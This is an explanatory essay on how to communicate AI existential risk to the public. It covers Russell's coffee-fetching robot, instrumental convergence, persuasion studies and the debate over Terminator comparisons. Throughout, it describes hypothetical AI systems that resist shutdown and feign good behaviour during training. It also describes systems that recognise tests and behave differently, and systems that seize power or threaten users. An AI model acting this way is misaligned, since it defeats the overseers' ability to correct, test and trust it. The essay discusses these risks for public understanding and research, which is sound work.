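# How to communicate AI risk to the public: stories, videos, Terminator comparisons and calls for regulation

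## What do people who warn about AI have to get across?

Researchers, campaigners, writers and film-makers who warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI) have to explain how advanced systems could escape human control, an idea that is new to most of their audience. They worry most about existential risks: human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. They also have to explain these risks while experts disagree widely about how likely they are. Some experts consider even extinction plausible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

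### The robot that fetches coffee

In a 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee while it is switched off. If it can work that out, it has a reason to disable its off switch, and perhaps to get rid of anyone who might interfere. This reason comes from the instruction to fetch coffee, so the robot doesn't need a built-in survival instinct, malice or consciousness.

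The owner wanted coffee, but she also wanted to be able to stop the machine, and it didn't occur to her to say so. Her robot is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the intended ones. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. It is difficult partly because the list of things people care about has no obvious end, and partly because developers train modern systems and cannot fully predict what behaviour the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes small laboratory examples of two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Sometimes a system learns the wrong lesson from its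 training. Researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

If the robot's job involved stamps or cancer research instead of coffee, it still couldn't do the job while it was off, and it could probably do the job better with more money and more computers. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. *no coffee if dead*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), states two of the claim's conditions: the agent has to understand that the coffee won't arrive if it is off, and nobody has taken other measures to prevent the behaviour. Russell thinks such measures are possible. A machine that is unsure what people value has a reason to leave its off switch alone,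 because a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine is about to do something wrong.

An ordinary robot that resists being switched off is a nuisance, because someone can still unplug it. The same behavior would be catastrophic in a superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Russell complains that people who propose to "just 'switch them off'" assume a superintelligent machine would not have thought of that.

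### From forums to legislatures

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener was already warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. For a long time afterwards, mostly specialists and enthusiasts discussed this worry, in web forums, magazine articles like Russell's and books such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell still thought there were probably decades left to plan.

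ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gave the subject a mass audience. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campaign groups began asking legislators for pauses, bans and treaties. In 2025 a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out, and a video based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might get out of control, drew millions of viewers. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They identify three debates that organise how people think about the technology. One is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, and another is whether AI is a passive tool or something more like a mind. A listener's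 answer to the second determines whether they take the coffee robot seriously as a warning.

### Messages and the forms that carry them

Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first, and people who warn about AI choose very different ones. An apocalyptic image shows the catastrophe, often with the killer robots of *The Terminator*, a comparison that people in the field dispute. An extinction message is the explicit claim that AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. A near-harm message concerns harms people already see or expect soon, such as job loss or danger to children. A regulatory message is mainly a demand for rules, a pause, a ban or a treaty. A technical explanation is meant to convey why alignment is hard, not only that AI is dangerous.

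Fiction, video, articles, talks and private briefings can each carry any of these messages. A ten-minute film about the coffee robot, for example, can end with an apocalyptic image of machines picking through the rubble of a ruined city. With the same footage, a narrator can state that a clever enough machine of this kind could kill us all. The film can instead show a barista who loses her job to the robot, or a child it knocks down. It can end by asking viewers to call their representative about a ban. All of these versions are about the alignment problem, but to teach it, the film would have to show something like an engineer who keeps rewriting the robot's instruction and finding that the robot still has a reason to stop people switching it off.

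Someone who finds that a video works may only have found that its message works, and a leaflet would have had the same effect. To separate the effect of a message from the effect of how it is delivered, a researcher has to change one and keep the other the same. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this for wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They took explanatory articles about AI and produced two versions with the same substance, one describing the systems in human terms ("how they think") and one describing mechanisms. Among 718 American readers, the version they read made little or no immediate difference to their opinions on nearly every question.

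### What counts as persuading someone

"Persuasion" covers at least five results: a person understands the problem, rates the risk higher, supports a policy, ranks the issue higher among her concerns, or does something about it. One can easily happen without the others. A viewer of the coffee film may follow the argument perfectly and still believe that superintelligence is centuries off, so her estimate of the risk doesn't change. Another may rate the risk very high because the music frightened him, without understanding why the robot guards its switch.

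People who are equally worried about AI can still disagree about regulating it. Using a nationally representative American survey from 2023, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that people who saw more risk were more likely to favour slowing or banning advanced AI. Support for regulation was also higher among people who trusted government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that awareness of AI did not lead directly to support for rules, which depended largely on whether respondents thought existing policy was adequate. Both studies are correlational, so they don't show how a message would affect people's views.

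People who warn about AI also have to raise the issue's salience, which is the rank people give it among the problems they care about. In a YouGov poll of July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they could agree without choosing between AI and other problems, such as the price of housing.

The best evidence that a message can improve one outcome without improving another comes from climate change, where researchers have had the money to test many messages at once. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of eleven exercises or, for comparison, a passage from a literary text. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to someone in a future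 generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Stirring up negative emotion raised willingness to share information on social media the most, by about 12 percentage points. The researchers also offered a number-checking task that paid for planting real trees. No exercise increased the amount of work people did on it, and these three reduced it. Fatigue may explain some of the reduction, since the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, and five others appeared to increase it once the researchers adjusted for time. Still, a campaigner who measured only sharing would have picked the emotional message without learning that people who received it did less of the tree-planting work.

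Hou and colleagues found a similar split on AI itself. They gave a separate group of 97 readers excerpts from articles about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, which is the danger such articles warn about.

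### Three audiences

The general public is the largest audience and the one researchers test most, usually through paid online panels. Its members start out knowing little about how AI could cause harm, and they are not obliged to learn.

Lawmakers have the narrower question of what the law should say. A warning about extinction gives them a reason to act but doesn't specify whether they should slow AI development, license it or forbid it. Bullock and colleagues treat soft measures and outright prohibitions as policies that people may support separately. Campaigners often reach lawmakers through private briefings, which aren't randomly assigned, so the evidence about this audience relies on campaigners' accounts of their own meetings.

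Even among the machine-learning researchers who build AI systems, many don't know the argument for AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But scepticism could easily be the cause of the unfamiliarity, since people who are worried may be more likely to seek out the literature. The percentages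 are also rough, because only about one in ten of those Field emailed replied.

### How to read an experiment on persuasion

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different messages and compares their answers. Suppose 2,000 people sign up. A computer randomly picks half of them to watch the coffee-robot film, while the other half, the control group, watch a film about gardening. Everyone then answers the same questions about AI. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and prior worry about AI, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the coffee-robot film caused the difference.

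A study of a talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows the problem with having no control group. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued his case and took questions for about an hour in all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 attendees before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI development, if left largely unimpeded, causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The argument may have persuaded them, but people may also revise an estimate because they are asked for it twice, or raise it because the speaker is present, a pressure Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the rise. The figures also describe people who chose to spend an evening hearing about the book, and a control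 group drawn from the same audience wouldn't have changed that. Hou and colleagues' test of the catastrophe articles also lacked a comparison group, since it compared those readers only with their own earlier answers.

What the control group does also matters. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, used two control groups. The main group spent about six minutes co-writing a personal story in which cuts to training grants meant a 14-month wait for a specialist appointment. One control group read a ready-made story about a girl cured by a new cancer therapy. These readers could guess just as well what the researchers hoped to hear, so a wish to please the researchers could hardly explain a difference between this group and the main one. The other control group co-wrote something with no policy content, which controls for the novelty of co-writing.

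Studies ask different questions on different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If people rate a risk from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 5 points. If the answers form a bell curve, the average person who saw the message gives a higher rating than 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. For an effect of 0.5 SD, the figure is 69%. The average doesn't show how many people changed their answers, since an effect of 0.2 SD could mean that everyone moved by 5 points or that a fifth of people moved by 25.

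Small studies can miss effects of this size. Field gave researchers one of four readings, from an emotional account of the near future to an ordinary news article, and found no significant effect on their views. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per reading if they split evenly. With groups that small, chance alone produces a difference of 0.3 SD or more about one time in three. With 1,000 people in each group, it rarely produces a difference of even 0.1 SD. So we can't tell from Field's result whether a reading was useless or moderately effective.

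## Is it right to say the danger is like The Terminator?

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a computer system that runs America's defences, starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Some people survive and fight back, so Skynet sends an android (Arnold Schwarzenegger) back in time to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to their leader, John. Most of the film is about the android. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Sarah and John try to prevent Skynet from being created. Anyone who tells the public that AI could kill everyone will eventually be asked, "like *The Terminator*?" For years, the standard answer among people who worried about AI was no.

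*Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, an article in The Conversation, gave one reason the comparison is wrong. The Terminator is strong, armoured and almost indestructible, but he isn't extremely intelligent, and of these traits only extreme intelligence matters.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, discussed the comparison with the podcaster Sam Harris. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Harris called the film's scenario a straw man, because nobody serious expects robots to become spontaneously malicious. Yudkowsky agreed, and said everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He had a more mundane worry, that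 developers might build a powerful system without really understanding what it was doing, and that a version they did understand might take two more years, which could be too late. He also complained that AI researchers dismissed the idea of a deceptive AI as "a Hollywood plot" because they thought nobody would bother to build one.

In March 2021, Matt Yglesias, the host of the podcast *The Weeds*, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Vox journalist Kelsey Piper whether that was for real. Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like the film. She thought science fiction about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the problem, because people who think of those robots find the whole subject ridiculous. She preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris, and the episode's listing, Vox's *An A.I. wrote this title* (2021), presents the choice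 as Skynet or Philip Morris. The point is presumably that a tobacco company kills its customers in pursuit of profit rather than out of hatred.

Dylan Matthews, also at Vox, put the standard answer in a headline: "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He based his article on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano doubts that failure will look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. In his first scenario, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which slowly leads to catastrophe. In his second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and the breakdown is sudden.

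### The case for saying yes

Piper's answer bothered skluug, a pseudonymous blogger who claimed no expertise in AI. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, skluug (2022) argued that people may eventually create AI more powerful than they are, and that this AI may not share their goals. The post treats these two possibilities as an adequate short summary of why AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They are also, in skluug's view, the premise of the *Terminator* films and the reason the stories make sense. When Yglesias asked whether the threat was real, skluug argued, the accurate answer was yes, apart from the time travel.

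According to skluug, people who deny that the danger is like *The Terminator* are usually afraid that their concern will seem ridiculous, as the film does to the public. But much of what the public finds ridiculous is the idea of an AI exterminating humanity, which the speaker still has to convey. A listener who hears "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then a description of machines killing everyone will wonder whether he has misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. He will also feel stupid for having made a good comparison.

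This is a strong point about the denial but a weaker one about the film, because nearly every story about a machine that turns on people has the same two premises. The premises also leave out a step, since an AI that is far more powerful than us and cares only about proving theorems doesn't obviously have to hurt anyone. Researchers usually fill this gap with instrumental convergence, which gives even this AI a reason to take our electricity. skluug thinks a short summary can omit this step, but Piper and Yudkowsky evidently disagree, since both complain that the film gives the machine the wrong reason for attacking us.

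### Does Skynet hate people?

The films give two explanations of Skynet's motive. In the first film, a soldier from the future tells Sarah that Skynet became a new order of intelligence and then "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". It took a microsecond to decide to exterminate them. In the second, a friendly android tells her that Skynet became self-aware and that its operators panicked and tried to pull the plug, and she replies, "Skynet fights back."

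Neither character mentions hatred, so skluug is right about the films on this point and Piper is wrong. skluug suspects that critics are remembering *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

It is less clear in the first film whether Skynet acts from self-preservation, because the soldier doesn't say what people threaten. skluug assumes they threaten Skynet. Yglesias (2022), in *The case for Terminator analogies* in his newsletter Slow Boring, assumes that Skynet was instructed to eliminate threats and counted everyone as one. On his reading, Skynet would have attacked even if nobody could switch it off, because its makers had given it a badly worded order. The second film fits skluug's description, since the operators are trying to kill Skynet.

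The coffee robot guards its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee, but even in the quoted scenes, nobody says what goal Skynet is pursuing. Yglesias connects survival to goals himself when he writes that Skynet can't achieve its goals if it's dead. A viewer who doesn't make that connection could just as easily conclude that a machine acquires a will to live when it becomes self-aware, which is a different theory that the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't need. As skluug points out, HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better illustration. HAL turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it thinks this would jeopardise the mission.

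### The rest of the film

Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. A takeover within a month is close to the scenario Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have worried about, in which a single system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger everyone. Christiano's first scenario is very different, because there may be no particular day on which things go wrong. His second scenario is closer to the film than Matthews made it sound. Matthews took "influence" to mean influence over people, as when a start-up founder wins over investors. Christiano replied that he had also meant control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

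The androids take up most of the screen time, but they have little to do with the actual concern and don't do most of the killing. Most people die because Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, knowing the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Yglesias thinks this is the part worth discussing. A computer can obviously launch a missile, so the open question is whether one could learn as fast as Skynet does.

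The time travel has no counterpart in reality, and people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* aren't asking about it. The human victory is a more serious mismatch. In the films, people and machines fight a fairly even war. The actual concern is that people would have no chance against a superintelligence. skluug puts the difference down to the needs of the plot, since there would be no film if humans couldn't win, and says the machines never do anything particularly clever. (Getting Russia to do the killing was quite clever.)

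The people who build Skynet resemble real AI developers more than critics remember. In the films they build it for defence, not to slaughter people as Matthews described. When the head of research in *Terminator 2* learns what his work will lead to, he helps the heroes destroy it. In a reply under skluug's post, someone who appears to be Matthews admits that he hadn't seen the film for a while. On rewatching *Terminator 2*, skluug also noticed a small alignment failure in it. John makes the friendly android swear not to kill anyone, and it immediately starts maiming people instead.

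The accurate answer to Yglesias is therefore that the danger is like The Terminator except for the robots, the time travel and the human victory, which are unfortunately most of what people remember about it.

### Robots, fair fights and looking foolish

Several people who replied to skluug thought the robots were the main problem with the comparison. A listener who pictures metal soldiers may conclude that AI is safe as long as nobody builds any, but the danger comes from the intelligence and would exist without a body. In *Domination*, Butterick calls this picture the "Skynet fallacy". He argues that an AI at war with us would have easier options than manufacturing humanoid soldiers, which film-makers choose because they look good. He prefers the comparison with HAL, which can't move around and has to work through the ship's systems and persuasion.

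skluug concedes that this objection "has the most legs", and recommends telling people that an AI could find many routes to power. skluug imagines the conversation going like this: the listener asks if it's like *The Terminator*, the speaker says "basically", the listener asks why we don't just keep AI away from the nuclear launch codes, and the speaker explains that there are plenty of other ways to take over. A robot army is an unlikely route, but people can picture it, and a speaker who insists on a more plausible one may spend the evening arguing about nanotechnology. This defence works if there is an evening. A headline with a picture of a metal skull doesn't come with a second question.

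Others objected that the films show a fair fight between humans and machines. One commenter complained that they spend hours on humans beating robots for every few minutes on the alignment problem. skluug replied that an unfair fight would make AI risk worse than *The Terminator*, and that people would still be alarmed by a nuclear holocaust followed by a long war. That seems right about how much people will care, but it doesn't address what they will want to do. Someone who expects a war might reasonably want better weapons or a resistance, whereas someone who expects to lose at once will want the problem solved before anyone switches the system on.

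Mauricio, another commenter, warned that the comparison might also make people think you are worried about AI because you saw it in a film. skluug's advice is to admit cheerfully that the concern sounds crazy but keep defending it. skluug later gave a more convincing reply, that communicators needn't bring up the film themselves. Listeners will notice the resemblance anyway, as members of focus groups did in 2026, and it makes no sense to contradict them. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that the comparison is a good way to introduce the subject.

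skluug called it dishonest to reject a true comparison because of its effect on listeners. Mauricio's main reply was that many messages reach busy people who are still deciding whether an idea deserves serious discussion. Machine-learning engineers and policy staff are especially likely to dismiss anything that sounds like science fiction, because their jobs select for practical people and many are already sceptical. A speaker who stresses the differences from the film isn't lying to them, because the differences are real.

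skluug accepted most of this, and in a follow-up post called the charge of dishonesty too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another is largely subjective. There were other concessions. The original post had treated Yudkowsky and Christiano as fair representatives of the field, which skluug withdrew after hearing from someone who had surveyed it. It should also have said that it was only about existential risk from misaligned AI. Biased algorithms and mass surveillance are AI risks too, and nobody would say they are like *The Terminator*.

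skluug came to think that the comparison "cuts both ways", because some people roll their eyes when told that the danger is like *The Terminator*, while others get bored and stop listening when told that it isn't. skluug still objected to the Philip Morris comparison, because "Philip Morris didn't take over the world" and a listener could come away unsure what the danger was. The remaining disagreement is about whom communicators need to persuade. If alignment needs public money on the scale of the Apollo programme, ordinary voters have to understand the problem, and comparing it to the film helps them do so. If a few thousand engineers and officials will decide the matter, Mauricio's advice is better. skluug admitted that experts may have to be persuaded first in any case, since the public became interested in climate change only after scientists had largely agreed about it.

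### Yglesias's case

A month after skluug's post, Yglesias defended the comparison as a fan who had seen both films dozens of times. He agreed that people will think you're an idiot if they believe you're worried about an android in a leather jacket. But he argued that most people will never read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that they like talking about films.

Yglesias also noticed that AI researchers who aren't worried dislike the films. He quotes a BBC article that compared the films' effect to that of *Jaws* on people's opinion of sharks, and in which a Facebook researcher said that an uncontrollable AI of this kind wasn't going to happen. Yglesias thinks worried researchers should embrace the films because they irritate the others. That doesn't follow, because the films could irritate researchers either by being effective or by leaving people with false beliefs. *Jaws* was effective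 and also left people with false beliefs about sharks.

Yglesias's best argument is about politics. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah thinks she can prevent the catastrophe by destroying one research programme. The third film shows that she only delayed it, which Yglesias finds realistic because destroying one laboratory wouldn't stop rival militaries from competing. He thinks an American ban would fail for the same reason, because China would carry on, and concludes that someone has to solve the technical problem. Campaigners who want a treaty would draw a different conclusion from the same film. The Philip Morris comparison doesn't prompt this discussion.

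Yglesias wrote a sample conversation between an AI safety researcher and a stranger. The stranger asks whether the job is about the Terminator, and the researcher says "Basically!" The researcher then explains that the worry is the part of the story where a system designed to defend the country decides that humanity is the real threat, rather than the androids with shotguns. The exchange takes about twenty seconds and addresses the robots before the listener can dwell on them. Yglesias wasn't sure, though, that it matters whether the public understands any of this.

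### The sceptics' complaint

Piper and Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because they wanted people to take AI risk more seriously, whereas the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wanted people to worry less about a takeover. In their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun argue that we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors were violent primates who used their intelligence to dominate. Female elephants and orangutans are intelligent too, but show little interest in dominance. They say this drive comes from natural selection. AI systems didn't evolve, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Zador and LeCun would rather people worried about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and inequality, which they think the Terminator distracts from.

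This is a persuasive objection to the idea of a machine that wakes up wanting to live. When Harris (2025) discussed survival instincts with Yudkowsky and Soares in *Can We Survive AI?*, Soares gave the example of the coffee robot, which has no such instinct. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about deception in the MIRI transcript. A conman who only wants money, and gets no pleasure from fooling people, will still fool them to get it.

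Zador and LeCun's real disagreement with Soares is about whether people can reliably choose an AI's goals. They assume we can, and mention Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Yudkowsky thinks a robot that followed this rule literally would never get round to obeying an order, because any action would leave some tiny chance of harm to someone. Zador and LeCun's article doesn't show that a system with badly chosen goals would be safe, but it shows how The Terminator can hurt the people who use it as an illustration. They describe even HAL as acting in "self-preservation" without mentioning its mission, and without the mission that motive looks like an animal instinct that a computer has no reason to have.

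### Claims that someone could test

Nobody in this dispute had data. One of skluug's commenters said that, as far as he could tell, thinking of the film usually didn't make the danger less plausible to people and seemed to make it feel more real. skluug mentioned a friend's mother who heard about AI risk and said "yeah, that makes sense." Piper, who thought science fiction had done harm, was also going by experience. Another commenter proposed focus groups, but someone else doubted they would help because he thought the audience that mattered was smart people who read long arguments.

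No experiment can settle whether AI risk is "like" the film, but much of the dispute is about how listeners react, which can be tested. Researchers could randomly give 3,000 people one of three explanations of AI risk. The first would open with Yglesias's "basically" and his correction about the androids, the second with "no, more like Philip Morris", and the third wouldn't mention any comparison. Asking how serious the danger is and how sensible the speaker sounds would test Piper's belief that the film makes people dismiss the subject, and skluug's belief that denying the likeness loses listeners. Asking why an AI might attack people would show how many say hatred or a survival instinct, and asking how it would do so would show how many can think only of robots. Running the same experiment on engineers and legislative staff would test Mauricio's claim that they react differently from the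 public. A question about weapons and jobs would test whether the Terminator distracts people from them. Asking everyone again a month later would test skluug's worry that people would remember nothing from the Philip Morris answer.

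## Can the technical problem be explained to people outside the field?

Anyone who says AI risk is "basically" like Terminator still has to explain why a machine would turn on the people who built it. The usual explanation has four steps. First, people can't fully specify what they want. Second, training may give a system a different goal from the one its developers intended. Third, a capable system with the wrong goal has reasons to hide it and resist correction. Fourth, tests may not reveal the problem in time. None of these steps requires mathematics, but newcomers tend to start with beliefs that make each one harder to understand.

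### Where newcomers get stuck

Most people accept that a wish can go wrong, because they know the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. They find it harder to believe that a superintelligent machine would make this mistake, since it would know that Midas still wanted to eat. But knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too, just as a tobacco executive can know that his customers want to live and still sell them cigarettes.

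People also expect machines to choose as they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked laboratory subjects to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and to predict what a generative AI system would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals' predictions also closely tracked their own choices. These problems were not matters of life and death, but a listener with this habit will fill the gaps in an instruction with her own common sense and not notice that the gaps were there.

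The coffee robot example is less helpful for explaining training. The robot's owner gave it a bad instruction, so the obvious fix is a better instruction. But the developers of a modern system can't write a goal into it directly. They reward behaviour they like, and the system may end up with any goal that produces this behaviour during training. Many people don't know that chatbots learn. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a poll in which 45% of respondents thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% knew that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better. Someone who thinks a chatbot follows a script will reasonably conclude that a programmer wrote any bad goal into it and can delete it.

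The standard analogy for training is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them a sex drive, which worked until people invented contraception. We know what natural selection favoured, but we mostly don't care about it. The analogy also helps with the Midas objection, since it shows that an intelligent creature can understand the process that made it without sharing its "aim". Its weakness is that natural selection can't look ahead, whereas engineers can watch a system in training and correct it. The agent that kept going to the place where its coin used to be is a less dramatic example, but engineers actually trained it.

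When speakers explain deception, listeners again picture a conscious, hateful robot. Field asked the experts in his 2025 survey for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one answered that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". A better comparison is a man who takes a warehouse job to steal the stock. He will be punctual and polite during his three-month probation without caring about punctuality. Similarly, a system that understands that its developers would change a goal they disliked has a reason to behave well until they can no longer change it.

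This step requires a system that has goals beyond the current conversation, understands its own situation and can plan. Few people start out picturing AI that way. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 American adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. A chatbot waits for a question, so it is hard to see what it would want to protect.

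The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Speakers can use this as an example of behaviour nobody intended, but it is a poor example of deception, because a system with something to hide wouldn't announce it. It is also unclear whether such outputs are an early sign of anything worse.

Tests may not show how an AI system will behave in use, because the system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Crash tests, which most of us picture when we think of testing, don't have this problem because a car hits a wall in a laboratory the same way it would on a motorway. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, since their software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas the worry is that an AI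 system would learn to do this without being programmed to. Even without deception, developers can't safely test what a system would do if it could seize power, because they would first have to give it that ability.

A newcomer who accepts all four steps has accepted that a catastrophe could happen, but not necessarily that it will. How likely it is depends on how well developers can correct systems as they go.

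### Is it worth explaining?

The best reason to explain the mechanism is to help people judge proposed fixes. Suppose a company promises an off switch, a longer list of forbidden actions and a safety exam before each release. Someone who knows only that AI is dangerous may be reassured, but someone who has followed the argument will ask whether the system would leave the switch alone, whether training would make it care about the list, and whether it could tell when it was being tested. They might also recognise a good idea, such as Russell's proposal for machines that are unsure what people value.

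Explaining the technical problem might also help people stay concerned after the first rebuttal they hear. Someone whose worry rests on a headline has no answer when a famous scientist says AI is only a tool. The research group AI Impacts saw how easily a rebuttal can work when it polled Americans in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked respondents to estimate the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read a short argument for the danger, and estimate again. In a small first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

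These people had just read an argument for the risk, so a summary evidently wasn't enough to keep them concerned. A fuller explanation might do better, but concern should survive a rebuttal only if the rebuttal is wrong. People who understand the subject may see weaknesses in the argument as well as strengths. None of the ten self-described experts in Kestin and Soares's survey raised their estimates after Soares's Harvard talk, and two lowered them.

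One argument against explaining the technical problem is that each step loses some listeners. If each of the four steps keeps 80% of the listeners who are still following, only 41% follow the whole explanation. A speaker who claims only that AI could kill everyone has just one point at which to lose sceptics. The real losses from explaining are probably uneven across the steps, since a listener who gives up at the training step can't follow the deception step.

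The public may also have little use for the explanation. Airline passengers support aircraft inspections without knowing anything about metal fatigue, and voters can support licensing AI developers without knowing how training works. I think this objection is strong for voters but very weak for the officials who have to decide what a licence should require.

Speakers who don't explain the mechanism have to ask people to take the experts' word for it. In AI Impacts' poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising respondents' estimates of extinction risk. This may be weak evidence about trust in experts, though. As one commenter pointed out, the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while respondents' own estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The 5% figure may have pulled their estimates down.

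### How would it kill us?

A listener who has followed the argument this far will want to know how a computer program could kill anyone. Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI might use nanotechnology, secretly designing microscopic biological machines that infect everybody and kill them all at the same moment.

Some readers are relieved to get an answer, because warnings about AI often become vague at this point, but others stop listening. One newcomer who looked up AI risk and found paperclip-making superintelligences and sudden explosions of intelligence decided the subject was stupid and not worth thinking about. Critics of the nanotechnology story argue that a premise should be easier to believe than the conclusion it supports. They would rather start with things people already accept, for example that computers are fast, remember everything and beat the best humans at chess. Some suggest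 using familiar attacks, such as faked video calls and hacked power stations. But these make people think of human criminals, and a listener may conclude that the answer is better cybersecurity.

Another option is to refuse to name a method. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves she will play. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, make a similar comparison when they ask whether humans, who increasingly lose games to AI, would also lose to systems that were as good at navigating the real world as AI is at games. But the chess comparison doesn't answer a sceptic, who may doubt that the real world has winning moves as chess does, at least for a program without hands.

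It helps to name a way AI could harm people, and one believable example is enough. It makes sense to begin with a mundane one, say that it is only an example, and keep nanotechnology for listeners who ask why people wouldn't just fight back. Each extra detail is another claim that has to be true, and someone who finds a flaw in the nanotechnology example may think the whole argument is flawed.

### What the experts know

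Field found that much of the explanation hasn't reached people who work on AI. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed were authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A third of his 111 respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name, and the figure was 58% for scalable oversight. (The survey's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21%, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

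However, vocabulary is a poor test of understanding. About 41% of respondents were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, an advanced topic in ordinary machine learning. 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some respondents must have accepted the idea without knowing the term. But in Field's statement these drives emerge "spontaneously", which sounds more like a survival instinct than like the coffee robot's reasoning.

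Respondents who knew more were somewhat more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

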